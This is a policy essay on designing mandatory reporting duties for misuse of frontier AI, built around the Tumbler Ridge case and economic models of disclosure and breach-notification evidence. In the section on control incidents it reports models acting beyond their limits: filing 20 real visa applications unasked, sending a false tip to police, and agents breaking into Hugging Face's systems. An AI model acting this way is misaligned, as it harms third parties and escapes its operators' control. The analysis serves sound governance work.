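# Designing Disclosure Obligations for Misuse of Frontier AI Systems

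## What an AI misuse report is and what makes it informative

An AI misuse report is a notice that a person has used an AI system to cause serious harm, or has tried to. The harm may be fraud, hacking, violence or work on a weapon. The sender is usually the company that runs the system, and the recipient may be the police, a regulator, another company or the public. Most of these reports are still voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies also decide how, when and what to report when AI systems break out of their limits, and that governments want this to change.

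In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review but did not tell the police, according to a letter from its vice-president for global policy to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public.

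OpenAI knew about the first account from June 2025. Its staff considered referring it to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), but O'Leary writes that they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The police needed to know at some point in the next seven months, and perhaps people in the town did too. Whether a report would have helped is now before the courts, where OpenAI disputes the accounts given by the families' lawyers and the province. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes suits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police, which OpenAI denies. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reports the provincial government's claim that one telephone call could have prevented the attack.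 O'Leary adds that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account today, so the same chats that fell below its old threshold would meet the new one.

### Misuse and its neighbors

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system to cause or attempt serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a plain example, a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with AI. Because attempts count, misuse also includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a request for help with malware that the model's safeguards blocked. Wei and Heim treat near misses as incidents, but official definitions often leave them out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the OECD and EU AI Act definitions rest on harm that has already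 happened. In June 2025 the Tumbler Ridge account was at most a near miss, so a duty to report only realized harm would not have covered it.

In a control incident, by contrast, the AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. This definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which follow the current administration in calling advanced AI "super intelligence". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, without being asked, filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Misuse differs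 from a control incident in that a person wanted the harmful act. If an outsider had planted the instruction in a web page the model was reading (a "prompt injection"), the agencies would not treat the result as primarily a control incident, because somebody did direct the agent.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that can go unused for years. In AI models, the typical example is a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards. The person who finds one may be a researcher with no bad intent, and the remedy is to fix the flaw. A data breach exposes personal data to someone with no right to it, as when an intruder copies a hospital's patient records, and need not involve AI.

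These categories can overlap. During a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a control incident at OpenAI and an intrusion at Hugging Face, and it would also be a data breach if the agents reached personal records. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials found that the event fell short of the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU.

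In slides on incident response, NIST, the US standards institute, proposed only two categories, one for attacks on AI systems and one for harm from their "misuse or malfunction". The second category combines incidents that call for different reports. After a malfunction, the developer holds most of the facts and can fix the fault, whereas after misuse there is a suspect, who has rights, may be innocent and may still be at large.

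### How a developer comes to know of misuse

A developer is the company that trains an AI model and usually offers access to it. Developers learn of misuse from automated classifiers, account reviews and outside tips.

Sidhu and colleagues describe the automated part. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen users' messages and the model's answers during the conversation. Slower classifiers that need more computing power then check the flagged exchanges. Other monitors periodically search pooled logs for patterns that real-time checks miss. Human reviewers separate real cases from false alarms, and they have more alarms to read if the company makes its classifiers more sensitive. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

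Tips matter because a developer's logs record only the conversation. A bank can see money leave an account, and a detective can find the chat history on a seized phone, but the developer sees neither event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operational incidents, so the figure does not carry over to misuse. Monitors would probably do worse at detecting misuse, since fraudsters try not to be noticed.

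A deployer, meaning a company or public body that builds a model into its own product or work, sees different evidence from the developer. A firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model may know its customers' names, payment details and past purchases, while the developer may see only a stream of requests under the firm's single account. Either could hold half of the evidence without recognizing it as a sign of misuse. It is also unsettled who should be looking. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

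Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run these models on their own machine, and no log goes back to the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which changed its strategy from one device to the next. If a criminal had released it, the model's developer would have learned of it when everyone else did. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writes of "different uncontrolled harms" from open-weight models. Even a well-drafted reporting duty will catch few of these harms if it applies only to developers, which is why Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting.

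### Who could act on a report

A report is for somebody. There are six likely recipients, and each has a different decision to make.

| Recipient | Decision a report could inform | What the report would need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Whether to investigate a person | Identity, the relevant messages, dates |
| Regulator | Whether to order a change in a developer's safeguards | How the user got past them, and how often others have |
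| Potential victims | Whether to take precautions | The nature of the threat and whom it concerns |
| Other developers | Whether to block the same user or method | Technical details of the account and the technique |
| Investors | Whether to buy, hold or sell the developer's shares | Likely costs, such as lawsuits and lost customers |
| The public | Whether to use the product, or press for new rules | Figures that people can compare across firms and years |

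No single document serves all six. Giving investors the messages that police need would violate a user's privacy, and publishing the technique that other developers need would show the public how to repeat the misuse. Governments also have reason to want reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that the UK government should learn of novel AI harms, including misuse, through incident reporting rather than from the news.

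How the recipient plans to use a report also affects whether anyone submits one. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few manage both to help people learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable for them. A voluntary channel meant for learning fails if the people who would use it expect to be fined.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) distinguishes reporting from two activities that people often call by the same name. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, in several directions, before anything in particular has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it usually runs one way. Incident response is the work of containing the event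 and recovering from it. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it predictably prefers narrow reporting duties for the firms that would bear them, but the distinction seems sound. In June 2025, OpenAI responded by banning an account but did not report, and the ban did not stop the user from continuing with another account.

The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. A police force without staff to read the reports does not benefit from receiving them. Reports also come after the fact, almost by definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists their uses as limiting further harm, finding weak controls and guiding corrections, but not preventing the original hazard.

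### The test of an informative report

A misuse report is informative if it is true, specific, timely and able to change a recipient's decision. A performative report complies with the disclosure rule but doesn't change what anyone knows or decides.

The requirement that a report be true needs to be stated explicitly. Hoefer describes another Anthropic episode, a control incident in which a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained that the correction came too late.

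A report is specific if the recipient can tell what to act on. The Frontier Model Forum calls the opposite "low-value noise", meaning information without context, priority or clear relevance to a decision. For example, a notice that a company "banned several accounts for violent content" is accurate but gives a detective no leads.

Whether a report is timely depends on who needs it to make a decision. A report on the Tumbler Ridge account lost most of its preventive value for police in British Columbia on February 10, 2026, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI's referral criteria were too strict could still have used it in March.

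The last condition is the hardest to meet, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose police will visit anyone whom they judge to have at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of attempting a killing. A report on a flagged account raises their estimate for its owner from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The report is true, and a hundredfold increase is a lot of information, but the police still won't visit. Now suppose a neighbor has independently reported something that raises the estimate another hundredfold. Together the two reports reach the threshold, though neither does alone. So a report that looks useless by itself may matter to a recipient who keeps reports and compares them, and the same reporting duty will be much less useful to a recipient who doesn't.

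By this test, a referral in June 2025 would have been early enough and presumably true. It is unclear how specific it could have been, since OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan. British Columbia asserts that a referral would have changed what the police did, but nobody has shown this.

The drafters of a reporting duty can influence these qualities through four choices: the threshold (what kind of event triggers a report), the deadline, confidentiality (who may see the report), and the safe harbor (protection from some or all legal consequences for those who report in a specified way). These choices are in tension with each other. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if the form is written as if the company has already found the root cause. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff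 as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, so companies have a reason to be less candid.

### Why breach and securities rules are the closest precedents

Duties to report AI misuse are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The closest older rules are breach notification laws, which require organizations to tell affected people, and often an authority, that personal data was exposed, and securities rules, which require listed companies to disclose important cyber incidents to investors. Both force firms to reveal digital harms they might prefer to keep quiet. Their effects can also be measured. American states adopted breach notification laws in different years, so economists can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one, and they can use daily share prices to measure how investors react to disclosures.

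The rules are also more complete than most of what exists for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as its example of a mature regime, with a 72-hour deadline, a named authority and fines for failing to notify. In the AI rules it surveyed, which exclude those of the United States and China, only three provisions state both a reporting period and a penalty.

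The analogy is weak in several ways, though. A breached firm is itself a victim, whereas a developer whose customer plans a crime has supplied the tool, perhaps unknowingly, and reporting means informing on that customer. A breach notice goes to the people whose privacy has suffered, but a misuse report reduces the privacy of its subject, who may be innocent, for example a novelist writing about a crime.

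The trigger differs too. Whether a data breach exposed records is a question of fact, though a firm may need weeks to answer it, while misuse often depends on what a user intended. Securities law has a looser trigger, materiality, which depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. But this test concerns the value of the company and reveals little about danger to anyone else. A fraud that ruins a dozen pensioners could be immaterial to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

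Finally, a breached firm generally knows whom to notify, because the stolen records name them. OpenAI had an account but no named target. People who receive a breach letter can change a password or freeze their credit, but the residents of a town can do little with a warning that someone has been asking a chatbot about violence. Evidence on how firms behave once they must disclose therefore probably applies to AI misuse better than evidence on how notified people protect themselves.

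## Why firms report or stay silent: the theory of mandated disclosure

A law that forces firms to report is only worth having if they would otherwise stay silent, and a well-known argument in economics implies that they wouldn't. The argument comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Milgrom imagines a salesman who has data about a product. He can withhold any of it but cannot lie, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer therefore assumes that whatever is missing is bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything, a result economists call unraveling.

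Suppose five AI developers have misuse records of different severity, and a large customer cuts what it pays each of them by the damage it expects. The right deduction is nothing for the cleanest developer, then $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million for the others. The customer knows these five figures but not which developer has which. If all five say nothing, it deducts the average, $20 million, from each. The two cleanest then publish their records to avoid that deduction. The remaining three average $30 million, so the $20 million developer publishes too. The last two average $35 million, so the $30 million developer also publishes. Only the $40 million developer is still silent, so the customer now knows the right deduction for all five without any law requiring disclosure.

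### When silence stops looking bad

Milgrom attaches two conditions to full disclosure: communication must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to detect withholding.

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition in 1983. Suppose publishing costs each developer in the example $12 million in legal fees and in secrets that rivals can use. The cleanest developer still publishes, because losing $12 million is better than a $20 million deduction. The four silent developers now average $25 million, so the second also publishes, at a total cost of $22 million. The remaining three average $30 million, but the third developer would lose $32 million by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the two with worse records.

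Ronald Dye dropped the second condition in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but there are five more developers that keep no misuse records and whose true figures average $20 million. They have nothing to publish, and the customer cannot tell them from developers that are hiding something. The three cleanest of the original five still publish. That leaves seven silent developers, five without records and two hiding $30 million and $40 million, with an average of about $24 million. Neither of the two has a reason to publish, and the worst gets a deduction of about $24 million instead of the $40 million it deserves. Hiding becomes safer as the number of firms that might plausibly know nothing grows. With 45 developers without records instead of five, the worst developer's deduction would be under $21 million.

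Misuse most resembles Dye's case, because outsiders rarely see what a user asked a model and so cannot tell whether a developer has noticed anything. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became public, which shows that a developer can plausibly say it didn't know. The assumption that nobody lies is also shaky. Milgrom justifies it by pointing to product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws, but a customer cannot learn from a demonstration how many dangerous accounts a developer found last year.

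Unraveling also requires an audience that rewards firms for disclosing. The people who gain most from a misuse report are police and potential victims, who may not be the firm's customers. Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018) argue in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation* that firms see the costs of notifying as high and certain and the benefits as indirect and uncertain, so few would notify without a law. The same is probably true of misuse reports.

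If unraveling worked here, developers would compete to publish their misuse records, and any that held out would lose business. A large developer that stays silent for years without losing business is evidence against it. Dye's explanation would be weakened if developers whose close monitoring is public knowledge disclosed no more than developers whose monitoring nobody can assess.

### The reporting condition

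Once a duty exists, a firm that has found an incident can weigh the cost of reporting against the expected cost of silence. It reports if

R_r ≤ p(S + R)

where R_r is the cost of reporting, p the chance that a hidden incident comes out, S the penalty for hiding it, and R the reputational loss when it comes out. The left side is certain. The right side is a gamble, and if p is small it is a good one for the firm.

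The table works through four cases in millions of dollars, with R fixed at 5.

| Type of report | Cost of reporting (R_r) | Chance of exposure (p) | Penalty (S) | Expected cost of silence | Does the firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Public | 5 | 0.83 (five in six) | 1 | 5 | Yes, just |
| Public | 5 | 0.1 | 45 | 5 | Yes, just |
| Confidential | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |

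In the first three rows, news of an incident does the same damage whether the firm or someone else reveals it. A firm that stays silent therefore risks only the additional penalty and has a good chance of avoiding the damage altogether. To overcome this incentive, a regulator must either uncover five in six hidden incidents or raise the penalty 45-fold. Keeping reports confidential achieves the same result without changing the penalty or the odds of detection.

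In the last row, reporting costs the firm only slightly less than silence. If the regulator's files might leak, the firm must add that risk to its cost of reporting. A one-in-fifty chance of a leak that costs $5 million brings the total to $0.6 million, equal to the expected cost of silence. A confidentiality promise would therefore do little to encourage reporting if firms only half believed it.

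A firm has more reason to report if a cover-up does more damage than the incident itself. Nieuwesteeg and Faure expect concealment to bring more and larger legal claims once it is discovered. If R were 20 and a public report still cost 5, the firm would report at a p of 0.24.

For misuse, the difficult term is p, the probability that a developer's silence is discovered. A completed crime often exposes what the developer knew, because detectives search the suspect's devices and lawyers demand the company's records. A near miss usually leaves no victim and prompts no investigation. When a developer first flags an account, p is roughly the chance that the user goes on to attack, multiplied by the chance that investigators then find the chats. If p is one in ten thousand, the penalty for silence would have to be about $5 billion to induce a confidential report costing $500,000, but only $10 million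 to induce a routine referral costing $1,000. The private incentive to report is therefore weakest at the early stage, when a report could do most to prevent harm, so a duty that covers this stage has to make reporting very cheap.

The condition assumes that firms decide by calculating expected costs, which may be too cynical. Staff may want to do the right thing, or refuse to break a law whatever the odds. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) leaves concealed breaches out of its model of firms' costs, and reports that privacy attorneys described firms as keenly aware of the consequences of breaking notification laws. One could test the assumption by comparing how often firms report incidents that victims are likely to notice with how often they report incidents that victims are unlikely to notice. If firms report both kinds equally often, something other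 than fear of exposure is driving them.

### Audits and honest ignorance

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, build this choice into a model of a reporting law with a regulator and two identical firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and a breach at one can spread to the other. Detection tools miss some breaches, and the paper's illustrations set the share at 20%, which Laube and Böhme consider optimistic. A firm that finds a breach decides whether to tell the authority. The authority uses the report to help protect the other firm, but the reporting firm gains nothing from it.

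The regulator enforces the duty with random audits. An audit always finds an unreported breach, and the firm then bears the disclosure cost plus a sanction. Since exposure and reporting do the same damage, R_r equals R, and the firm reports if p, now the probability of an audit, is at least R/(S + R). Without audits, p is zero and no sanction is large enough to make the firm report. With too few audits, firms may spend more on security but still report nothing. If p is far above the threshold, they spend more on security than is good for society.

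The required audit rate can be impractical. If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator must audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculate that it would need over 40,000 audits. Nieuwesteeg and Faure do a similar calculation for the 132,000 organizations supervised in the Netherlands. They assume that an audit uncovers half of concealed breaches and that one official can complete 20 audits a year. To catch 10% of hidden breaches, the data protection authority would need 1,320 auditors, at about €132 million a year. It had 72.5 full-time staff. Nieuwesteeg and Faure estimate that if a quarter of them did only audits, the chance of detection would be about 0.27%. That estimate looks too high, because 0.27% is the share of organizations that would be audited, and only half of those audits would succeed.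 At 0.27%, the penalty in the first row of the table would have to rise from $1 million to about $1.8 billion. The maximum GDPR fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Raising the sanction allows fewer audits, but the sanction also falls on firms that were honestly unaware of a breach. In the model, an audit shows that a breach happened but not whether the firm knew, so a firm whose tools missed the breach faces the same sanction as one that concealed it. If the regulator raises the sanction and cuts audits to the new minimum rate, the average burden on unaware firms stays the same but is concentrated on the few that are audited.

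Laube and Böhme conclude that a duty to report to an authority lowers total costs when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs are low, detection tools rarely fail, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They add that there is little evidence for the last condition. It matters at least as much for misuse, because a report about a fraudster who has moved to a rival's model helps only if somebody passes it on.

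Auditing AI developers would be easier in some respects. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could visit half of them every year without a large staff. An auditor could look for unreported misuse in the company's own records of flagged accounts, reviewers' notes and bans, since searching users' conversations for it would be hopeless. Those records show what staff knew, which the audits in the model cannot establish. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an auditor could have asked to see how OpenAI decided not to refer the account.

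The model's sharpest prediction is that fines without any means of discovery produce no reports. A surge of reports under an unenforced law, about incidents nobody else could have discovered, would refute it. Laube and Böhme mention that California's breach law led to a great deal of reporting, which they attribute to firms having few compensation claims to fear. This means R_r was low, so the case fits the reporting condition.

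### A discount for coming forward

Another way to change the calculation is to reduce the penalty for firms that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model people who may commit a harmful act. The authority examines each person with probability p and imposes a sanction s on those it catches. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller amount r instead, so people confess if r ≤ ps. This is the same reporting condition as before, where r is the firm's loss from reporting and s is its total loss if exposed.

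The authority should set r, the penalty for a firm that comes forward, equal to ps, the probability of detection times the full penalty. If exposure would cost a firm $50 million and the chance of it is one in ten, a firm that comes forward should pay $5 million. Offenders expect to pay the same as before, so the discount does not weaken deterrence. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess, and offenders who dislike risk are better off with a certain penalty than with the chance of a larger one. The discount has to be largest where detection is least likely, and at one in ten it is 90%. Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often too small, which is one of their explanations for why people don't come forward.

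These savings can disappear if reports are expensive to handle. If an examination costs $100,000 and the chance of one is one in ten, each confession saves the authority $10,000 on average. But the authority must now process the nine cases in ten that it would otherwise have missed. If processing a case costs $5,000, this adds $4,500 per confession on average, and the authority still saves money. If processing costs $12,000, it adds $10,800, and the authority would have done better without the scheme. This is a concern for a regulator that expects many trivial reports.

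The model fits misuse imperfectly because its reporter is the wrongdoer, whereas a developer that reports a user is mostly a witness. It fits better where the developer is itself at fault, for example because it ignored a known hole in its safeguards. In that case, complete immunity would remove the deterrent, because if r is zero, anyone can do harm and confess without penalty. A discount on the penalty for late or missing safeguards preserves some deterrence. If regulators introduce a discount of the right size and confessions do not increase, or if violations increase although offenders expect to pay as much as before, the model is wrong about what motivates firms.

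### When penalties produce too many reports

The danger discussed so far is too few reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyzes the opposite problem, too many reports, in money laundering, where banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. A bank pays a fine for failing to report a transfer that prosecutors later prove to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

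In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, receives a signal that is either high (probably laundering) or low (probably legal), and then decides whether to report. The crucial assumption is that the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was. If fines are low, the bank doesn't monitor. If they are in a middle range, it monitors and reports only the high signals, so the government can use the reports to decide where to look. If they are very high, it reports everything, because even a low signal leaves a small chance of laundering and of a ruinous fine.

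A developer's flagged accounts could follow the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 accounts raise strong suspicion, and one in a hundred of their owners is planning violence. Another 100,000 accounts raise weak suspicion, and one in ten thousand of their owners is planning violence. Each group contains ten dangerous people. A report costs $1,000 to prepare, and if an unreported user attacks, investigators have an even chance of discovering that the developer had flagged the account. The developer will report the strong cases once the fine exceeds $200,000, but won't report the weak cases until it exceeds $20 million.

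With a fine between these two figures, police receive 1,000 reports, of which ten are real. With a fine above $20 million, they receive 101,000, of which 20 are real. If police have time to investigate only 1,000 and cannot tell strong cases from weak ones, they will find ten dangerous people under the lower fine and, on average, 0.2 under the higher one. Filing low-value reports to avoid a penalty is called defensive reporting. Under the higher fine, it also puts nearly 101,000 people with no violent plans in a police file. Takáts mentions a false money-laundering report on Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, but his equations leave out the harm to innocent people.

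In his model, the rate of successful prosecution is the same when banks report everything as when they report nothing, since neither singles anyone out. Overall welfare is lower when they report everything, because the banks have also paid for monitoring and paperwork. Nieuwesteeg and Faure describe a similar effect, which they call notification fatigue, among people who receive breach notices. Each additional notice makes recipients less attentive to all the others. Nieuwesteeg and Faure also expect firms to over-notify as a precaution when the fine is high and the threshold is vague.

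Takáts concludes that if reports are very cheap compared with monitoring, no fine works well, because any fine high enough to make a bank monitor also makes it report everything. He therefore suggests lower fines and, where necessary, a fee for each report. In the example, if an automated form cut the cost of a report from $1,000 to $10, the developer would start reporting weak cases at a fine of $200,000 instead of $20 million. His conclusion seems to contradict the reporting condition, because cheap reports made early warnings worth filing.

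The two results are compatible if one separates the reputational harm of a report from the staff time it takes. Confidentiality reduces the reputational harm that deters firms from reporting serious incidents. A requirement to explain why a case is serious preserves the work that deters them from reporting trivial ones. A form that demands the relevant messages and a reviewer's assessment would work somewhat like Takáts's fee. It would also undermine the crucial assumption, because police could see how worried the developer was and begin with the worst cases. Some tension remains, because the same requirement makes early warnings more work to file.

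Another of his results is that fines for missed reports should fall as the underlying crime becomes more harmful, which goes against political instinct. The government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that kept quiet is more likely to be found out and has a stronger incentive to report even if the fine stays the same. By this reasoning, a developer that stays silent about a mass-casualty plot needs a smaller statutory penalty than one that overlooks a moderate fraud, because investigators will go through its records anyway.

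The model has had some influence, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) treat useless reporting as a crucial flaw that any anti-money-laundering system has to address. The evidence is mixed. Takáts points out that in the United States fines and reports rose while prosecutions fell, which is consistent with the model, although other things changed in those years too. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected Italian banks with changes at uninspected ones. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This counts against a simple version of the theory in which more pressure always means worse reports. It is still compatible with the model itself, in which pressure helps up to a certain point,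 because Italian banks may not have reached that point. Stronger evidence against the model would come from a country that raised penalties to extreme levels and still saw the share of useful reports hold up.

### The incentive not to look

All these calculations apply once a firm has found an incident, but a firm also chooses how hard to look. If it must report only the incidents it knows about, it can avoid reporting by looking less. Nieuwesteeg and Faure warn that a high fine can discourage firms from detecting breaches.

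In the third row of the table, the penalty is $45 million and the chance of exposure is one in ten, so a developer that discovers an incident expects to lose $5 million whether it reports or hides it. A developer that never looked cannot owe a penalty for concealment. It risks only the $5 million reputational loss, which at the same chance of exposure is an expected loss of $500,000. Discovering the incident therefore adds $4.5 million to the developer's expected loss, before counting the cost of monitoring. This means a penalty just large enough to make an informed developer report also discourages developers from looking for incidents. If a confidential report costs only $500,000, the informed and uninformed developers expect to lose the same amount, and the duty to report no longer discourages looking.

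AI developers can reduce monitoring in many ways, such as making their classifiers less sensitive, employing fewer reviewers or deleting logs sooner. Each of these has an innocent explanation, such as cost or privacy. Lawsuits, like fines, can discourage monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI executives overruled recommendations to alert the police, and a developer that had never reviewed the account would have had no recommendations to overrule. But developers also have reasons to monitor. They want to keep fraudsters off their systems, and a company that plainly failed to look for misuse may face worse lawsuits than one that saw something and misjudged it.

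A regulator can remove the advantage of ignorance by punishing firms for incidents they should have found. The sanctions in Laube and Böhme's audit model do this because they apply to every unreported breach. But such sanctions are unfair to firms that looked carefully and missed something, and they may push firms to invest too much in detection. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), which presents a second model, finds that firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices may shift their priorities toward prevention. A narrower remedy would be to require a minimum standard of monitoring and penalize developers that fall below it, whether or not an incident occurred.

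A fall in reports could mean that there is less misuse or that developers are looking for it less, so counting reports cannot show which of these predictions is right. A better measure is the share of AI-assisted crimes, among those that police uncover by other means, in which the developer had already flagged the account. If that share falls after a reporting duty takes effect, developers are probably looking less. If it holds steady or rises, the fear that they would look less was misplaced. Calculating the share would require police records of the crimes and developers' records of the flags.

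## Did breach notification laws reduce breaches and raise security spending?

Counts of data breaches, like counts of misuse reports, depend on how much firms find and reveal, but economists have had two decades of data to work around this problem. California enacted the first breach notification law in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. No other state followed until 2005. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a law, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018.

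State notification laws vary. In at least 25 states, a firm must notify people once it has reason to believe that an unauthorized person acquired their data. In others, it must do so only if harm is likely. Some laws also require notice to the state attorney general, and some let victims sue. The law that applies depends on where the customer lives, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' records has to follow California's law.

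### How a notice could reduce harm

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, describe two ways these laws could work. Victims who receive a notice can close accounts, alert their bank or freeze their credit file to stop others from borrowing in their name. Firms have to pay for letters, call centers and often credit monitoring, and their reputation suffers, which gives them a reason to spend more on security even if no customer acts on the notice.

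*Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model of how a firm sets its security budget. The firm increases spending until an extra dollar reduces expected breach costs by only a dollar. Suppose $100,000 of additional security lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point. A firm that would lose $9 million in a breach won't buy it, because it saves only $90,000 on average. If a notification law adds $2 million to the cost of a breach, the average saving rises to $110,000 and the firm buys the additional security.

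Some economists doubted that either route was necessary. Lenard and Rubin, whose objections Romanosky and colleagues summarize, argued that businesses such as banks and merchants already bore most of the cost of identity theft, around 90% by one industry estimate. But the business that bears the cost is often not the one that lost the data, which weakens the objection.

### Comparing states that adopted at different times

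Identity theft was rising across the country while states were passing these laws, so a before-and-after comparison would make almost any law look harmful. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the change in a state that adopted a law with the change in a state that had not. The table gives invented figures for identity thefts per 100,000 residents.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
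|---|---|---|---|
| State that adopts a law | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| State without a law | 70 | 84 | +14 |

Theft rose by 8 in the adopting state and by 14 in the other one. If the adopting state would otherwise have followed the same trend, theft there would have reached 94 instead of 88, so the estimate is that the law left theft 6 lower than it would have been. Because states adopted their laws in different years, economists can repeat this comparison many times, which makes a local scandal or recession less likely to drive the result.

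The method fails if states passed laws because identity theft was about to get worse. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this and found that states with more identity theft did not adopt the laws earlier or faster. The California bill also seems to have passed with a good deal of luck. One of its sponsors credited, among other things, a spelling error and the quirks of a departing senator.

A harder problem is that each law protects a state's residents wherever the firm holding their data is based. A national retailer based in Ohio had to notify its Californian customers from 2003, whether or not Ohio had a law. If such firms improved their security everywhere, states without a law also benefited, and comparing states makes the laws look less effective than they are. Suppose that in the table this spillover prevented 4 thefts per 100,000 in the comparison state. Without it, theft there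 would have risen by 18, and the estimated effect of the law would have been a fall of 10.

### Identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues used the complaints that victims in all 50 states filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009, grouped into six-month periods. In an early version of the paper, adopting a law reduced identity theft by 5.7% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. They value this at about $87 million a year. The published version puts the fall at 6.1%, according to Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*

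The result is somewhat fragile. When Romanosky and colleagues measured thefts per 100,000 residents instead of the percentage change in thefts, the estimate was about 4% and marginally significant. *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?*, by Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, cites the same work for a fall of 2% that was not statistically significant. That figure presumably comes from a still earlier draft.

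The abstract presents the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the FTC's figures cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets and mail. Breach notification laws can affect only the thefts that involve firms' data. In a study of Secret Service cases, 26.5% of those with a known source began with data from firms. If that share held nationally, the laws would have to prevent more than a fifth of such thefts to reduce all identity theft by 5.7%. That is a lot to expect from notification letters, especially since fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people whom the data broker ChoicePoint notified took up free credit monitoring.

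Victims' complaints may understate the benefit of a notification law, because the law draws attention to identity theft and may lead more victims to report it. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting mentions of identity theft in local newspapers, and their result held.

The FTC's data cannot show whether any drop in theft happened because victims protected themselves or because firms lost fewer records. To find out, researchers have to look at what firms did.

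### What firms did

Murciano-Goroff tracked the age of web server software at 213,810 American companies, using response headers that the Internet Archive had been saving for years. A server sends this short header when a browser requests a page, and it often names the software the server runs and the version. Old versions have known security holes, so the age of the software is a rough indicator of how seriously a company takes security.

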